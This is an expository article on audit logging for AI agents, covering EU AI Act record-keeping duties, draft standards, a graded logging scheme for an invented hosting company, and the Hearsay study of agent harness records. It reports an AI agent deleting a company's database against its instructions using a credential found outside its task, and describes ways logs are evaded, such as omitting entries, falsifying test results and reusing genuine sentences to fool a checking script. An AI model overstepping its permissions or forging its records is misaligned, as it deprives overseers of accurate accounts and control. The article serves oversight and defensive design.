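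The Act largely leaves open how strong the evidence must be. The same Help Net Security article notes that Article 12 does not require tamper-proof logs. The article, written by someone building a log-signing tool, argues that a log that can be altered undetected has no value as evidence. That goes too far, since other records may support such a log, but the Act does leave a gap. Zhao adds that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, such as "a person approved every external email".

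None of these duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026, moved their start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I products. According to its recitals, the reasons were delays in producing technical standards and in setting up national authorities. A type of system lawfully on the market by the relevant date can generally stay there without meeting the new duties until its design changes significantly. Machinery is now treated separately. The Commission must add Article 19 and other requirements to machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

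Two unfinished standards are meant to supply the detail. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard, describes common logging capabilities for AI systems. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported on 5 June that it had reached the final-draft stage. The European draft, prEN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 for part of its content. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the EU intends to harmonise the European standard under the AI Act, so a company that follows it would be presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027, six months before the first duties apply.

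*AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft from CEN, one of Europe's official standards bodies, ties record-keeping to reversibility. The provider must assess whether any harm it has identified would be irreversible and, if so, keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it. That is a better rule than a fixed six months because the retention period depends on how long the harm takes to appear. But the draft counts property damage as harm only when it can lead to injury or interfere with fundamental rights, so the loss of a car rental firm's bookings would probably not qualify.

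### An invented company and its four grades

Larkfield, an invented company, hosts websites and databases for small businesses, and its agent takes 100,000 actions a day. Grade 1 covers about 90,000 reads, searches and refunds under $50. Grade 2 covers another 9,000 edits that staff can undo by restoring a tested backup. Grade 3 covers 960 actions, such as changing customers' live websites or making supplier payments that Larkfield could usually get back with the supplier's help. The remaining 40 are irreversible and go into grade 4. On a typical day, these are 22 deletions of databases whose owners have left, 15 instant payments above $10,000 that the bank cannot recall, and 3 changes to the logging system.

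Larkfield's record grades use several components outside the agent, including a gateway that the agent's actions must pass through, as emails do in Zhao's example. A checkpoint is a short signed statement that gives the number of records in a log and the fingerprint of the log's current state. Larkfield sends its checkpoints to an outside witness, which stores them. Reconciliation compares two separately written records of the same actions to find what either lacks.

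| | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | Harness | Harness | Harness and gateway | Harness, gateway and authorization server, with at least one writer outside Larkfield's control |
| Timing | After the action, in batches | Within a second of the action | Before the action and again after it | Before the action, which waits for outside confirmation, and again after it |
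| Content kept | Action, account, program, time and result | Grade 1 content, full arguments and the earlier value | Grade 2 content, the permission and the policy version | Grade 3 content, the exact command, the grant and the state of the backups |
| Outside checkpoint | Every day | Every hour | Every 10 minutes | Before each action |
| Retention | 6 months | 1 year | 3 years | 6 years, or longer if harm could surface later |
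| Checks | Daily automatic check of the hash chain | Daily chain check and a monthly test restore | Daily chain check and weekly reconciliation | Same-day reconciliation, with a person examining every mismatch |

The retention periods come from existing rules. The AI Act requires at least six months, and the federal minimum for retrievable logs is one year. American broker-dealers must keep order tickets for three years and their daily record of trades for six. Larkfield has to follow any longer term that the law sets for its business.

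The largest step is from grade 3 to grade 4, because a grade 4 action cannot go ahead without a confirmed record. The agent cannot delete the database, for example, until the outside party confirms that it holds the entry. In the lower grades, the action goes ahead even if the record fails, and the failure is found later. Larkfield accepts that for a website edit it can reverse, but not for a payment that the bank will not return.

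If all four grades share one hash chain, each checkpoint covers every entry written before it. Grade 1 entries then get checkpoints far more often than once a day, with no extra work. This helps investigators because the harmless reads before a deletion often explain how the agent came to make it.

### Giving everything the top grade

Giving all 100,000 daily actions a grade 4 record would spare Larkfield the work of grading and ensure that no action was graded too low, but it would add long delays. If each outside confirmation takes 5 seconds, the 40 irreversible actions wait a total of 200 seconds a day, which nobody would notice. All 100,000 would wait 500,000 seconds, or almost six days for each day of work. An agent that handled one action at a time could finish at most 17,280 in 24 hours, even if the actions themselves took no time.

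Running six copies of the agent at once could make up for the total waiting time if the work divided neatly between them. But a task whose steps depend on each other would still slow down. If the agent needs 200 steps to repair a customer's website, the repair takes nearly 17 minutes longer.

Staff time is a bigger problem than waiting. Suppose one reconciliation in 1,000 produces a false mismatch, perhaps because two components round a timestamp differently. With 40 actions a day, staff have to investigate a false mismatch about every 25 days. With 100,000, they get 100 a day and will probably start closing them unread, so they could easily overlook an entry that is really missing. Larkfield would also have to store the full content of everything its agent reads, including its customers' private data, for six years, and every read would stop whenever the outside party went offline.

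Most agencies missed the deadline for M-21-31, a rule that eventually covered every type of log. This gives some support to this argument, although the rule concerned the logs of whole government networks, and agencies may have missed the deadline for reasons other than volume.

Those who want one grade for everything are right that every action should be hashed. Adding an entry to a hash chain takes a tiny fraction of a second and needs no outside party, so Larkfield does it for all of them. Only the measures that take much more time, storage or labor need to be limited to some actions. These are waiting for confirmation, keeping full content for years and having people examine mismatches.

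### How actions end up in the wrong grade

Many small actions can together have a large effect. A $40 refund by Larkfield's agent is grade 1, but 3,000 of them cost $120,000. Reading one customer's address is harmless, but an agent that reads them all into one file creates a copy of the customer list that somebody could leak. The grader therefore needs running totals for each account, recipient and type of action. When a total crosses a limit, the next action gets the grade of the total. By then the agent has already taken the earlier actions, so even a grade 1 entry must hold enough detail for someone to reconstruct the series. The grader should also assess bulk approvals as a whole. In Zhao's example, one grant may list several documents for one recipient, and the grader should consider what they reveal together.

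Losing backups can also make an ordinary deletion irreversible. The command stays the same, so a list of dangerous commands will not catch this. Crane blamed the shared volume for the loss of PocketOS's backups, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026). Abdelwahab, however, says Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. He says the old API route extended the deletion to the backup entries, which made the backups look unavailable in the customer's interface.

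On either account, PocketOS had no backup less than three months old that it could see and restore itself. A grader should count a backup only if the organisation can restore it, has tested doing so, and stores it where the action cannot reach it. By that standard, the PocketOS deletion belonged in grade 4, even though Railway later found the data. Deleting the last good backup also belongs in grade 4, because it makes the next mistake with the live data permanent, even though it does no visible harm on the day. The grade 4 record therefore includes the state of the backups just before the action, which investigators may be unable to establish afterwards.

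Unfamiliar tools are harder to grade because the grader has no history for them. The simplest rule is to put anything unknown in grade 4 until a person has graded it. If 1 percent of Larkfield's actions were unknown, this rule would add about 83 minutes of waiting a day. That delay would be tolerable for a while, but annoying enough to give people a reason to finish the grading.

Some familiar tools are just as hard to grade, because each can do almost anything. The PocketOS agent used a common command-line program for web requests to send the deletion to the general address of Railway's API. Abdelwahab's printed copy of the request shows that only the word "volumeDelete" in its body marked it as a deletion. A grader that sorted actions by tool or by web address would have missed it. A gateway that reads the body would catch this case, though probably not a deletion hidden inside a script.

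When the grader cannot tell what a request will do, it can grade the request by the worst action the credential allows. The agent's token gave access to the whole Railway account, so every unclear request that used it would have gone into grade 4. With a token limited to the staging environment, those requests could have gone into a lower grade. Narrow credentials therefore reduce Larkfield's record-keeping as well as the damage an agent can do.

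An agent should not have the final say on how its own actions are graded. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the PocketOS agent had instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands without an explicit request. To follow those instructions, the agent had to judge whether a command was irreversible, which is a form of grading. Either it misjudged the deletion or it judged correctly and went ahead anyway. If it had also set the grade for the audit record, that grade could have failed in the same way, and the deletion would then have had the weakest record.

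An agent's opinion can still be useful for raising an action's grade. Larkfield lets its agent do this but never lower a grade, so a mistaken warning causes a delay of a few seconds. The gateway sets the grade from a list that the agent cannot edit, and each audit entry includes the grade and the version of the list. Developers have a milder form of the same conflict of interest, because they want their software to run quickly and a lower grade means less waiting. Someone who is not responsible for the agent's speed should approve every change that lowers an action's grade.

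### Changes to the logging system

The grader should rate a change to the logging system as severely as the worst action it could hide, which puts it in grade 4. Switching off a log for an hour costs nothing and affects no customer directly, and one command turns the log back on, but nobody can recreate the missing entries. At Larkfield's usual rate, an hour covers about 4,200 actions, including one or two irreversible ones. This average understates the danger, because an intruder or a dishonest administrator would choose the hour with care.

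Besides turning off logging, this category includes removing a type of event from the log, shortening a retention period, replacing a signing key, changing the clock, sending checkpoints to a different witness, and giving someone permission to edit or delete entries. It also includes changing the list of grades. If an administrator moves database deletions down to grade 1, the agent can then delete a database without outside confirmation and without any component breaking its rules.

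The existing system must record the change and get the outside party's confirmation before the new settings take effect, because those settings could otherwise suppress the record of the change. A second person should also approve the change, just as the top federal level requires two approvals for retiring logs.

In an emergency, such as a faulty logger copying customers' passwords into its entries, staff should not have to wait for a second approval or for an outside party that may be offline. Larkfield lets them stop the logger at once, but the gateway then sends the witness a record of who stopped it and when, and blocks every grade 4 action until logging resumes.

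## What to record, and when to record it

Suppose Larkfield's agent deletes a database named bakery-17 because it believes the owner has closed her account. Six months later, the owner says that she had asked Larkfield to keep it. Larkfield now has to explain a decision that took less than a minute, using whatever its systems wrote down at the time. Bindschaedler and colleagues divide the record of an action into eight fields. For this deletion, the fields might hold the following:

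| Field | Entry for bakery-17 | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The model proposed the tool "delete database" with the arguments "bakery-17" and "keep no copy" | What the model asked for |
| Policy evaluation | Deletion policy, version 12; verdict: ask a person | Which rules applied that day |
| Human approval | Duty manager, 10:02:14 UTC, with the text on the manager's screen | Who agreed, and to what |
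| Execution | The full request that the gateway sent to the database host | Whether the command matched the proposal |
| Effects | The host's reply and the list of databases before and after | What changed |
| Context provenance | Hashes of the closed-accounts list and the support ticket that the agent read; production environment | What information the agent had |
| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent program, the deletion tool and any add-ons | Whether a software fault could explain the result |
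| Delegation provenance | The billing agent's request, the hash of that request in its own log, and the limits of its authority | Who asked for the work |

The record needs separate fields for the action the model proposed and the action that was executed, because other software sits between them. If the model asks to delete "bakery-17" and a faulty tool treats that as the start of a name, the tool will also delete bakery-170. An investigator with both fields can see that the tool widened the request, but would probably blame the model if the record held only the executed command.

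The gateway, rather than the agent, should record the environment, because an agent that mistakes production for staging will log the wrong one. The gateway should also record the model's name and version, because a provider can replace a hosted model without changing any file on Larkfield's machines. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not list the model's name and version under code provenance.

Delegation is the hardest field to fill when the agents belong to different organisations. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend a signed token recording how much authority one party passed to the other. But Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that existing tokens were meant for a single organisation and a few handovers, and they do not adequately express authority that passes from agent to agent.

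### Three specifications and their standing

No finished standard defines these fields. The Flight Recorder is a research design with a prototype of about 1,500 lines of code. Two other proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops Internet standards.

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a complete log format with twelve mandatory fields. It is an individual draft, so no IETF working group has adopted it. The current version dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It still gives August 2026 as the start of the EU AI Act's high-risk duties, although that date has since moved.

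*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is mainly about how agents prove their identity and get permission, but it also sets a minimum for audit logs. An IETF working group on software identity adopted the draft and has replaced it with its own, draft-ietf-wimse-aims. Adoption commits the group to working on the text, which can still change. The table uses the last version of the original draft, dated 6 July 2026.

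| Flight Recorder field | Sharif | Kasselman and colleagues' minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Tool name and a hash of the arguments | Action requested, and the resource or tool |
| Policy evaluation | Outcome, such as "denied"; optional policy reference and refusal codes | Authorization decision, and any risk assessment behind it |
| Human approval | Optional note of a person's intervention; reason for passing a decision to a person | The user the agent acts for, if any, but no separate approver |
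| Execution | No separate field for a command that differs from the proposal | None |
| Effects | Outcome and a hash of the tool's response | None, apart from later remedies or withdrawn permissions |
| Context provenance | Optional hash of the input | None |
| Code provenance | Agent version; optional model and tool versions | None |
| Delegation provenance | Receiving agent, its trust level and a hash of the task | Agent and the user or system it acts for |

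Kasselman and colleagues' minimum would show that Larkfield's agent had permission to delete a database, but not whether the agent deleted it. Unlike the eight fields, it usefully includes any later withdrawal of a permission and the reason for it. If Larkfield cancelled the agent's access at 10:05, an investigator would want to know why.

Sharif's format has broader coverage but keeps much of the content only as hashes. The record may omit raw inputs and outputs, so an operator who wants them must store them in a separate system. If Larkfield kept only the hash of the arguments, an investigator could test a guess such as "bakery-17" by hashing it in the same encoding, but could not read the name from the record. Bindschaedler and colleagues also store the full content, encrypted, apart from the hash chain, and warn that nobody can recover it if that store is lost. For grade 4 actions, the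 content store therefore needs the same protection as the log.

A common standard will probably not be ready soon. On 6 July 2026, the IETF declined a request for a meeting session on auditing agents, according to the history of Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) are continuing the work as an individual draft, *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*. They argue the work is needed because existing audit tools often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated what and what the user intended.

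### An approval must name the arguments it covers

Suppose the agent had asked the duty manager only "Clean up databases from closed accounts?" The manager, thinking of three databases on that morning's list, pressed "Approve". The agent then found bakery-17, mistook its account for a closed one, and deleted all four databases. The log has "approved: true" beside each deletion. This is accurate because the manager did approve a clean-up, but it does not show whether the approval covered bakery-17.

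A useful approval applies to one exact request. Larkfield can arrange this in four steps:

1. The gateway puts the proposed request, with every argument, into a fixed encoding and hashes it.
2. It shows the approver the same request, with the customer's name beside the database's.
3. The authorization server checks the approver's identity and issues a grant that contains the hash and an expiry time.
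4. Just before acting, the gateway hashes the request again. It refuses to proceed if the hash differs, the grant has expired or the agent has already used it.

If the agent adds bakery-17 after step 3, the hash changes and the gateway blocks the request.

Bindschaedler and colleagues likewise want a signature or token that ties the approver to the specific action. Kasselman and colleagues add that a click in the agent's own interface is not enough to authorize anything. The agent should then get a decision from the authorization server, which might send a request to the user's phone. They concede that their suggested protocol is poorly suited to confirmations in the middle of a task. They also describe short-lived tokens tied to details such as a payment's amount, so that someone who steals a token cannot use it for a larger payment.

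An approver who sees the exact arguments may still not know what they are agreeing to. "Delete every database marked closed" may cover three databases at the time of approval and four a minute later, so the gateway should turn it into a list of names before asking for approval. If an argument is the name of a script, the hash has to cover the script's contents, because someone could edit the file after the approval.

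The gateway should also write the text that the approver sees. An agent that has misunderstood an account's status would describe the request wrongly, and the manager would approve that description. Even if the text is perfect, a record of its display shows only that the information was on the screen. If the manager pressed "Approve" one second after a list of 60 databases appeared, the times of the display and the approval are good evidence that the manager didn't read the list.

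### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

People who design agent logs disagree about the text that a model writes while working out what to do. In a report on agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) ask developers to log this text. Their report accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report on AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They want the log to cover how the agent divided up its goal, which plans it rejected, and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. They argue that because an agent acts through long chains of steps, an investigator has to reconstruct its decisions as well as its actions.

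In the bakery-17 case, the text might show that the agent planned to export the data first but dropped the plan after misreading an old support ticket. The eight fields would show that the agent had read the ticket, but not that it had considered an export.

Bindschaedler and colleagues leave a model's reasoning text out of the record. They cite its variation between models, privacy, intellectual property and the possibility that a model provider's contract forbids customers to log it. In its guidance, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, Google asks for intermediate reasoning only where feasible and warns that attackers target logs because they may contain users' inputs and sensitive tool arguments. Reasoning text adds to that risk because a model may copy a password or a diagnosis into it from a file.

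Sharif's format allows only a hash of the reasoning, which is of little use unless somebody has kept the text.

The Consensus has a good case for grade 4 actions, where the text may point investigators to a cause they would otherwise miss. The text is only a lead, because it may not match what led the model to act. It is somewhat better evidence than the PocketOS agent's confession, because the model writes it before acting. Larkfield could keep the text in a separate encrypted store where its contract allows, put its hash in the audit record, and make sure the record's other fields are sufficient without the text.

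### Writing the intent before the action

A program that acts first and logs afterwards may crash in between, leaving a deletion with no record. Database designers long ago dealt with a similar problem through write-ahead logging, which saves a description of each change before making it. For a grade 4 action, Larkfield's gateway follows the same order:

1. It writes the intent, with the policy verdict, the approval and a unique request number. It then waits until the entry is durable, which here means that it would survive a power cut and that the outside party has confirmed its copy.
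2. It sends the request, with the same number, to the database host.
3. It writes the outcome as a new entry that refers to the first.

The March version of Sharif's draft had no rule about whether the software should write a record before or after an action. Sharif admits in the August version that a log could follow the old format perfectly without giving any evidence that a policy check had stopped an action. Sharif has added a mandatory field for whether the software wrote the record before, during or after the action. In high-risk systems, the software must write a record before every payment, every delegation to another agent and every change to an outside system.

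That field is easy to falsify, because software can mark an entry "before" even if it wrote the entry after the action. The outside party's receipt is stronger evidence. If the receipt is dated 10:02:20 and the host's log records the deletion at 10:02:26, the intent was recorded first, unless the two clocks disagree by more than six seconds.

The word "success" is also ambiguous in Sharif's format. In a record written after an action, it means that the action worked, but in one written beforehand, it means only that the action was permitted. After a crash, an investigator who overlooks the difference could conclude that an untouched database had been deleted. Separate words such as "authorized" and "completed" would prevent the confusion.

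The next table shows what a crash of the gateway leaves behind at each point.

| When the gateway crashes | What the log shows | State of the database | How Larkfield settles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intent is durable | Nothing, or an intent without the outside party's confirmation | Intact | The gateway has sent nothing, so it closes any partial entry and the agent proposes the deletion again |
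| After the intent is durable, before sending | Intent, no outcome | Intact | The host has no request with that number; once the request expires, the gateway records "not carried out" |
| After sending, before the host acts | Intent, no outcome | Intact, though the host may still act | The gateway asks again after the request expires and records the final answer |
| After the host acts, before the outcome is durable | Intent, no outcome | Deleted | The host returns the result for that number, and the gateway records it with the time of the enquiry |
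| After the outcome is durable | Intent and outcome | Deleted | Nothing remains to settle |

The log looks the same in the three middle rows, so Larkfield cannot tell from the log alone whether bakery-17 still exists. It can find out reliably by asking the host, if the host stores request numbers and rejects any request that arrives after its expiry time. If the host accepted late requests, a reply of "no such request" might only mean that the request had not arrived yet.

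If the host does not store request numbers, the gateway has to check the system's state. A missing database shows that somebody deleted it, but not whether this request did. Payments are harder, because a bank statement with one $12,000 payment does not show which of two identical requests went through.

Resending the request is dangerous unless the target recognises the number and returns the earlier result without acting again. Otherwise, a repeated payment could result in Larkfield paying a supplier $24,000. If the target cannot give an answer, the gateway should leave the intent marked "unresolved" and pass it to a person. That person should record their findings in a new entry and leave the original intent unchanged.

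Under Sharif's crash procedure, if an agent stops without closing its session, monitoring software should add a closing entry with the outcome "failure". The label describes the session, not its last action, which may well have succeeded.

### When the log is unavailable

A system that records its intent before acting needs a rule for what to do when the log cannot accept an entry. AU-5, a control in NIST's security catalogue, requires the system to alert chosen staff within a set time when logging fails. The organisation decides what else should happen, and NIST's examples range from overwriting the oldest records to shutting the system down. An optional addition, AU-5(4), requires a full or partial shutdown, or a limited mode of operation, unless there is another way to log. NIST does not include it even in its list of controls for high-impact systems.

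The Flight Recorder sends its checkpoints to a public blockchain, but lets the agent keep acting when the blockchain is unreachable. Without new checkpoints, an intruder has more time to rewrite recent entries undetected. Keeping the agent running is a reasonable priority for file searches, but it means an irreversible deletion could go ahead without outside evidence, which Larkfield may need most for that kind of action.

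Larkfield blocks only grade 4 actions, which causes little delay. At 40 of these actions a day, a two-hour outage would hold up three or four. Deleting a departed customer's database can wait a few hours, but a payment may have a deadline, so Larkfield has a second outside party ready to confirm entries.

Blocking also means that anyone who can disable the log can stop the agent's most important work. And a blocked agent may look for another way to act, as the PocketOS agent did when its first credential failed. The block works only if the agent has no credential of its own for the blocked actions.

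For some actions, waiting causes harm. Suppose an agent controls a pump that adds a chemical to drinking water, and a sensor detects an overdose. Stopping the pump could ruin equipment further along the line, so the action might belong in grade 4. But waiting five seconds for outside confirmation would let more of the chemical through, and during a network failure confirmation might never arrive. The controller should write a short entry to its own protected memory, which takes about a millisecond, and stop the pump whether or not that write succeeds. It should send the entry to the outside party when the connection returns.

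Without strict limits, people could use this exception to avoid the normal record. Engineers should list the exempt commands in advance with fixed arguments, such as "stop pump 3", and the agent should not be able to add to the list. The system should log each use with the sensor reading, and a person should review it promptly. Restarting the pump should need the full grade 4 record, because a delay does little harm. Engineers also have to judge each stop by its effects, since stopping a cooling pump could be worse than leaving it on.

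### Clocks and sequence numbers

Each entry needs a sequence number, so that a jump from entry 41 to entry 43 shows that one is missing. It also needs a clock time, and preferably a shared request number, so that a reader can match it with a customer's email or the database host's log.

Sharif requires every timestamp to state its offset from UTC, recommends millisecond precision and forbids an entry from having an earlier time than the one before it. The last rule catches crude backdating, but a legitimate clock correction can also violate it. If the system sets back a clock that is three seconds fast, the correct time for the next entry may be earlier than the last entry's, and the logger must either write a false time or fail the check. A better design takes the order from sequence numbers and records each clock correction as its own entry, with the time before and after.

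An agent that controls its own clock can also write false times. Sharif suggests comparing them with the times in replies from outside tools, or using a timestamping authority, an outside service that signs a record's hash together with the current time. The signature proves the record existed by that time, but not when the action took place.

Sequence numbers can mislead when an agent does several things at once. If it starts two searches together, the one that finishes first may get the lower number even though neither affected the other. Bindschaedler and colleagues add an optional label for actions that ran together, so that readers don't mistake their order for cause and effect. Sharif requires a separate session for each parallel path, with a link from the session that started it.

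Without a time for each action, sequence numbers cannot always establish whether an action came before or after an event outside the log. Larkfield deleted bakery-17's database at 10:02. Suppose the owner had emailed at 10:20 to say that she wanted to keep her account, and the log gave only one time for each hourly batch of entries. The sequence numbers would show that the approval came before the deletion, but not whether the deletion came before the email, because the mail server does not use Larkfield's numbering. Larkfield could not use its log to prove that it deleted the database before she wrote.

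The same log could not show how long the manager looked at the request, or whether that morning's backup had finished before the deletion. Larkfield should therefore record when the agent proposed the action, when the manager saw it, when the manager approved it, when the gateway sent it and when the result came back. Otherwise, it can recover those times only from someone else's records, such as the database host's log.

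## Who should write the record

Those five times are useful only if the log contains the action. With most agents, that depends on the harness, which writes the only log. Suppose Larkfield relied on its harness alone, and the harness passed on the request to delete bakery-17 but failed to log it. The log would go straight from the previous action to the next one, with no gap in the sequence numbers, because the harness assigns them as it writes each entry.

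The harness can seal its log by computing a hash chain, checksum or signature over its own entries. This seal would not reveal the omission either, because it covers only what the harness wrote, as in Zhao's example of the unlogged email. To find the gap, someone has to compare the log with a record from a second writer, a party or component that the harness does not control.

### The Hearsay study

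In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined how far an outsider can trust a harness's own record. They first searched the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the program that wrote it. None of the frameworks kept one. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework alone wrote it, in one case with its own checksum. The other thirteen kept nothing comparable.

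A language model did this search and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company repeated it, also found no such record, and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. No person rechecked this finding. The study excludes products whose source code is not public, such as Claude Code.

The researchers then tested a seal by adding a hash chain to aider, a coding harness, and modifying aider to write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a statement, which the model never made, that every test had passed. The hash chain verified on all 28 records.

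SWE-agent, a research harness, lost entries from its record without any tampering. It accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends more than one in a reply, or a call contains an argument SWE-agent does not accept, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the saved record lacked at least one tool call. In total, 37 of the 412 calls were missing.

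SWE-agent had refused at least 35 of those calls, so the records mostly left out attempts, not completed actions. An investigator would still want to know that an agent had tried to delete a database before it did something harmless. Of 365 unaltered records, 33 would have misled a reader. SWE-agent produced 31 of these, and the other harnesses produced only two. All 33 looked complete, so a reader could not have told which ones they were.

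### Can a careful reader tell?

For the main experiment, Dai and colleagues ran five harnesses on fourteen short programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production incidents, and six came from a public collection of software bugs. Each harness attempted each task twice. The five harnesses completed 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5 and another 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Three of them also completed a total of 84 runs with GPT-5.5.

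The records helped with diagnosis. Three AI models that read the records of the Claude runs correctly named the software fault in 91, 81 and 74 percent of the runs. When the models saw only the final code, none named the fault in more than 17 percent.

The readers were much worse at noticing changes to a record. The researchers copied 115 records from the Claude runs and removed, rewrote or added one item in each copy. They refined the changes until Claude Sonnet 5 could not reliably pick out the altered copy when shown both versions. Each reader then judged one copy at a time. Twenty volunteers did the same, with three people judging each copy and the majority deciding.

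| Reader | Altered records called altered | Clean records called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Even the best of these results would be of little use for screening. If 10 records in 1,000 had been altered, Claude would flag about 5 of them and about 50 clean ones. Gemini would flag 8 or 9 of them, but also more than 400 clean ones. These rates are for careful alterations, and clumsy ones would be easier to spot. The volunteers were acquaintances of the researchers, so professional investigators might do better than they did.

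Omissions were especially hard to detect because a missing reply often leaves no trace. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 that lacked a reply, but also 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude doubted all 14 records with the invented test result, however, probably because they contained no output from the supposed test.

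The models also classified quoted passages as resting on more than the agent's own words 18 to 55 percentage points more often than was correct. An organisation therefore shouldn't use a model to decide which parts of a harness's log to trust.

### A ledger outside the harness

The researchers' remedy relies on the fact that every harness must call a model and act on its surroundings. They placed a proxy, a relay program, between the harness and the model to log every request and reply. Another recorder logged every program that started and every file that changed. The researchers kept these entries in a ledger outside the harness.

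A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record. If a model reply is in the ledger but not the record, the harness left it out. If a statement is in the record but not the ledger, the harness or a later editor added or changed it. The script found all 14 omissions and all 14 inventions in aider's 28 false records.

The best test used the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, because the researchers had fixed the comparison rules before any of those records existed. The script found 64 of 66 planted alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 clean records. It was right to flag 15 SWE-agent records that had no planted alterations, because they lacked calls the model had made. It missed 4 of the 19 records with such gaps, so it did somewhat worse on real omissions than on planted alterations.

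On the DeepSeek runs, the script found 109 of 115 alterations in records that the researchers had not used to write the rules. With the exemptions they had named beforehand, it also wrongly flagged 37 of 115 clean records. That number fell to one after they exempted more kinds of text that harnesses legitimately add, but this result is less reliable than the detection figure because they had already seen some of those records.

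They later ran the other two harnesses with GPT-5.5 under the same fixed rules. The script found 52 of 56 alterations and raised no false alarms on 56 clean records. Zero false alarms in 140 records is still compatible with a true rate of about 2 percent. At Larkfield, which has 40 grade 4 records a day, that rate would produce nearly one false alarm a day.

Dai and colleagues also gave DeepSeek the rules and the ledger and asked it to add entries that would escape notice. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the script checked only whether the ledger contained that sentence. Limiting each ledger entry to one match in the record stopped every attempt in a second round, though it wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness. Payments need this stricter matching, because a copied confirmation could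 pass for a second payment of the same amount. Unique request numbers would make the matching easier.

### When the harness also lies to the model

A log of model traffic contains whatever the harness sends to the model, true or false. To test this, the researchers modified a harness to change failing test results into passing ones before either the model or the record received them. The false results then appeared in both the record and the ledger's log of model traffic, so the two matched.

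Exit codes in the other half of the ledger revealed the falsified results. The operating system gives each program an exit code when it finishes, and by convention any code other than zero means failure. In all 11 runs where the harness falsified a result, the exit code contradicted the record. None of 14 runs without falsified results had such a mismatch.

Giving the ledger to a reader did not have the same effect. In two of these runs, the fault remained unfixed. Claude recognised this when it read only the harness's record, but when it also read the ledger, it wrongly reported the fault as fixed in both runs. The script that compared exit codes was more reliable than a model reading both accounts.

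An exit code shows that a program failed but not what it printed. This matters most at the end of a run, when the harness may never send the last tool result back to the model. The one rewrite that the script missed in the 84-run test changed "failed" to "passed" in such a result. If Larkfield's agent stopped immediately after deleting bakery-17, the database host's reply might not be sent back to the model either. The gateway's own log of the reply would then be better evidence.

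The experiments covered coding tasks of at most seven minutes, not payments or remote deletions, and the researchers ran both the agents and the ledger. The results are strong evidence that comparing two records works better than reading one, but they do not show how many errors a bank or hosting company should expect.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

Comparing two records is of little use if the agent can write to both. In the researchers' first arrangement, the harness received the login for the ledger's database, and both recorders shared one account, so the harness could have added rows that appeared to come from the outside recorder. None of the five harnesses did so.

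For the GPT-5.5 runs, each recorder had its own account, which could add rows under its own name but could not change or delete any. The harness ran in an isolated network whose only exit was the proxy, and no connection got out by another route in the 84 runs.

Isolation can also break features that seem unrelated to logging. In an earlier trial of the isolated network, aider could not download its list of model settings, so it fell back to a much shorter reply limit, and seven runs ended after one call. The researchers set the limit by hand and repeated the test. Larkfield should expect similar problems and test the isolation before the agent does real work, because staff who discover a problem later may be tempted to open a second exit.

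The PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task, so Larkfield shouldn't leave a logging credential anywhere its agent can read. The log should also be in a separate cloud account, so that a token with full power over the database's account can't delete both. The harness needs permission to add entries to its own log, but it shouldn't be able to access the gateway's log, or to stop or reconfigure either recorder.

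These restrictions bind the agent but not the company. In the experiment, the owner of the ledger's database could still remove the safeguards and erase rows, so a component can be independent of the agent but still under Larkfield's control. Larkfield needs a record that is independent of the agent to discover the agent's mistakes, but a customer who distrusts Larkfield will want one from outside the company.

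### Five places for a second writer

| Second writer | What it can record | What it misses | Usual controller | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Each request sent through it, with the arguments and the reply | Requests by any other route | The operator | Rerouting every tool; work stops if the gateway fails |
| Authorization server | Who approved which action, when and within what limits | Whether the action happened | The operator, or the service that issues the permission | Approvers' time |
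| Operating system | Programs started, files changed and network connections | The purpose of a request, and its effects on other companies' machines | Whoever administers the machine | Extra computing and specialist staff |
| Model provider | Everything sent to the model and every reply | Whether a proposed action ran | The provider | Fetching and storing copies before the provider deletes them |
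| Receiving institution | The request as it arrived and the result on its own system | Requests that never reach it, and who approved them | The bank, cloud host or other institution | Persuading it to supply reliable records |

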